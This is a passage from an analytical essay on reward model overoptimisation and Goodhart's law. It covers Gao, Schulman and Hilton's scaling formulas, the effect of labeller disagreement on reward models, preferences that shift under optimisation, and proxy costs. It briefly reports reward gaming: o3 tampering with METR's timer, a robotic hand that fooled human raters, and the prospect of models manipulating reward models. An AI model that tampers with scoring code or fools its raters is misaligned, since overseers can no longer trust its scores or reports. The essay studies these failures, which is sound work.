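Developers who train a language model to be helpful have no instrument like a clock to measure helpfulness, so they ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict those choices. They can then train the language model to increase the reward model's score, or generate many answers and keep the one that scores highest.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model, the "gold model", in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and scored the results with the gold model.

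Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far optimisation has moved the distribution of answers from where it started. If the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, then

d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

and the gold score, measured from its starting average, was close to

d · (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score rises, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for up to 60,000. Those sixty times as many answers only increase d from about 2.4 to 3.2, because d grows roughly like √(ln n), as the error in the programmer's winning reading did.

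When they instead trained the language model on the proxy's score by reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

d · (α − β ln d),

which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer before the gold score fell.

Gao and colleagues relate the curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants. Regressional Goodhart explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but with independent normal errors it can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length when answers are already far too long. They expect causal Goodhart to look much like the regressional kind here. For example, if informative answers happen to be longer, the proxy may reward padding that adds no information.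 They left out adversarial Goodhart because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

This is a reasonable interpretation, but the experiment didn't separate the mechanisms. Heavy-tailed errors could also make the gold score rise and then fall. Under Kwa and colleagues' theorem, though, it would fall only to its starting average, while both formulas eventually go below that.

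Given what later models have done, lack of ability is no longer a good reason to leave out adversarial Goodhart failures, or to expect that a model won't manipulate a reward model. For example, o3 tampered with METR's timer. That was an attack on scoring code, so it doesn't show how often a model would manipulate a reward model.

The experiment also shows less about human values than its subject suggests. The gold model gave each answer one definite score and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as better. In effect it was a meter, and the proxies were like the cost models compilers use to predict running times. The programmer's straight line also led her past the best block size, even though nobody disputed what a millisecond was. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can also differ from what people really want, and that their set-up leaves this out.

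Compiler developers deal with bad predictions by timing the winners and training the cost model again. Gao and colleagues estimated what the same remedy would do for a reward model. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh labels and a new proxy for each. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the final gold score is

k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d · (α − β ln d) + βd ln k.

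The last term is the gain from fresh labels. This gain offsets the loss attributed to extremal Goodhart, but not the regressional part.

When real people replace the gold model, fresh labels bring the proxy closer to what the labellers choose. If they choose badly, no physical measurement will reveal the error. Contested values therefore make extremal failures harder to find and correct, though they don't create a new kind.

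### Why more ratings don't settle a disagreement

People's ratings vary for two reasons. Someone may rate the same answer 6 today and 7 tomorrow, and two people may want different things. Suppose σ is the typical size of the day-to-day error, D is the typical lasting difference between people, and n randomly chosen people each rate an answer m times. The error variance of their average is then

D²/n + σ²/(nm).

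Asking the same people again shrinks only the second term, while asking more people shrinks both, so a large enough survey will estimate the population's average rating to any desired precision. But that average may not be what the developers should maximise.

In this invented example, 60% of users want short answers and 40% want full explanations. The ratings contain no error at all.

| | Users who want short answers | Users who want explanations | Average |
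|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Answer B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

A developer who wants the highest average or goes by majority vote will choose A, while one who wants to avoid serving anyone badly will choose B. If half the labellers come from each group, A's average drops to 5.5 and B has the higher average, so the ranking by average depends on the mix of labellers.

Majority votes can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose one person prefers A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't reproduce all three majorities. True running times can't form such a cycle, because if A is faster than B and B is faster than C, then A is faster than C.

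Judges of computer programs also disagree, but a test can often settle the disagreement. When the two AI judges in KernelBench-Verified disagreed about a GPU kernel, the cause was sometimes faulty algebra, which the right input would expose. More often, the kernel handled special cases differently from the original, and someone had to decide whether users would care.

Day-to-day error in ratings causes ordinary regressional Goodhart, probably on a larger scale than with a decent timer. Disagreement between groups is a new problem, because the model M = G + noise assumes a single G and here each group has its own. Selecting for the average rating also favours answers that suit whichever group supplied most of the labels, and having the same group rate the winner again won't remove that bias.

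### When optimisation changes the goal

Optimisation can also change people's preferences. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose preferences shift with an algorithm's recommendations. Even in this very simple model, optimising the measure could harm the goal. They point out that developers who test an algorithm on fixed past data can't detect this, since the data don't respond to the recommendations.

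Suppose a viewer would rate cooking videos 7 out of 10 and angry political videos 4. A recommender wrongly predicts that she would rate the political videos 8, so it shows her nothing else for a month. By the end, she does rate them 8. Checking the score against her current preferences now reveals no error, even though the month was bad by her original preferences.

This is the clearest case of a failure that can't happen with a physical cost. The intervention changes G until it matches M, whereas in causal Goodhart it changes M without changing G. The argument that nothing goes wrong when M equals G holds only if the optimiser can't change G.

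Such a change isn't always bad. A person who comes to love opera after a few reluctant evenings may be glad that somebody ignored her earlier tastes. To tell a good change from a bad one, we have to decide which of her preferences should count, and we can't decide that from the ratings. The programmer can also change her mind, and decide after seeing a fast program that she cares more about memory, but her change of mind doesn't alter the program's running time of 75 ms.

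### Checking a score that has no limit

A running time can't fall below what the hardware allows, but a reward model's score has no such limit, so a very high score may be suspicious but is never impossible. Adding 100 to every score would leave the comparisons between answers unchanged, and Gao and colleagues had to set each model's starting average to zero before they could compare scores.

Some physical checks still apply to hospital waiting times because they are measured in minutes. A patient can't leave before arriving, and too many stays of exactly four hours will make an auditor suspicious. But waiting times don't measure whether the care was good. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* argues that when hospitals report meeting a target, neither the government nor the public can tell whether all is well or the hospitals have gamed the target.

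This makes adversarial Goodhart worse without changing how it works. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. It fooled the people giving the feedback, much as a contractor got a false reading from the programmer's timer by hiding work from it. A pressure sensor in the hand would have shown whether it was holding the ball, because grasping is a physical fact. But if a language model advises someone to leave her job, in a warm and confident tone that labellers like, no sensor can measure whether the advice is good, and a second labeller may be swayed by the same tone.

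### Is every cost a proxy too?

Thomas and Uminsky write that "Any metric is just a proxy for what you really care about". On this view, physical costs are proxies too. People want low energy use only to save money or limit climate change, and they want the money for something else. A joule count would then differ from a helpfulness score only in degree.

Thomas and Uminsky describe a model that was supposed to predict strokes from medical records. Some of its best predictors, such as accidental injuries and colonoscopies, made no medical sense. The records showed who had seen a doctor, had the right tests and received a billing code for stroke, so the model was largely picking out people who used a lot of health care. The proxy failed because the records measured something other than strokes, even though nobody disputes what a stroke is or that it is bad.

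But most of their cases concern measures such as clicks, test scores and arrests, so they aren't evidence that a well-defined cost fails in the same way. A better test is a buyer who wants only a lower bill.

A household choosing between two electricity tariffs gets the same electricity either way. Tariff A costs £100 a year plus 25p per kilowatt-hour, and tariff B costs £250 plus 20p. If the household expects to use 3,500 kWh, B looks cheaper, at £950 against £975. If it actually uses 2,500 kWh, it will pay £750 on B instead of £725 on A. A supplier might also leave an exit fee out of its quote. The household can still lose money through a bad forecast or a dishonest seller, but each loss can be measured in pounds and will show up on the next bill.

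The household presumably wants the £25 for some further purpose, so the bill is still a proxy in Thomas and Uminsky's sense. But one family member may want to give the money to charity and another to spend it on lottery tickets, and they will still agree on the cheaper tariff. When options differ only in cost, everyone who would rather have more money ranks them in the same order, however much their values differ. The proxy can mislead them only if the options also differ in some other way they care about.

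That condition is strict. If the household minimises its bill by any means, it can turn off the heating, and then the family has to agree on how cold is too cold. If one supplier buys wind power and another buys gas, the cheaper tariff may no longer suit everyone. Thomas and Uminsky are right that most real targets lie between a fixed cost and a contested value, and that a cost can move towards a contested value once people can change what they get for the money.

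Waiting times pass the same test under the same condition, since almost everyone would choose the hospital with the shorter wait if both gave exactly the same care. The programmer can check that two sorted files are identical, and an engineer can check that two suppliers deliver the same voltage. But when a hospital moves a patient to a ward at 3 hours 59 minutes, two good doctors may never agree on whether the care was as good as it would have been with another hour of observation.
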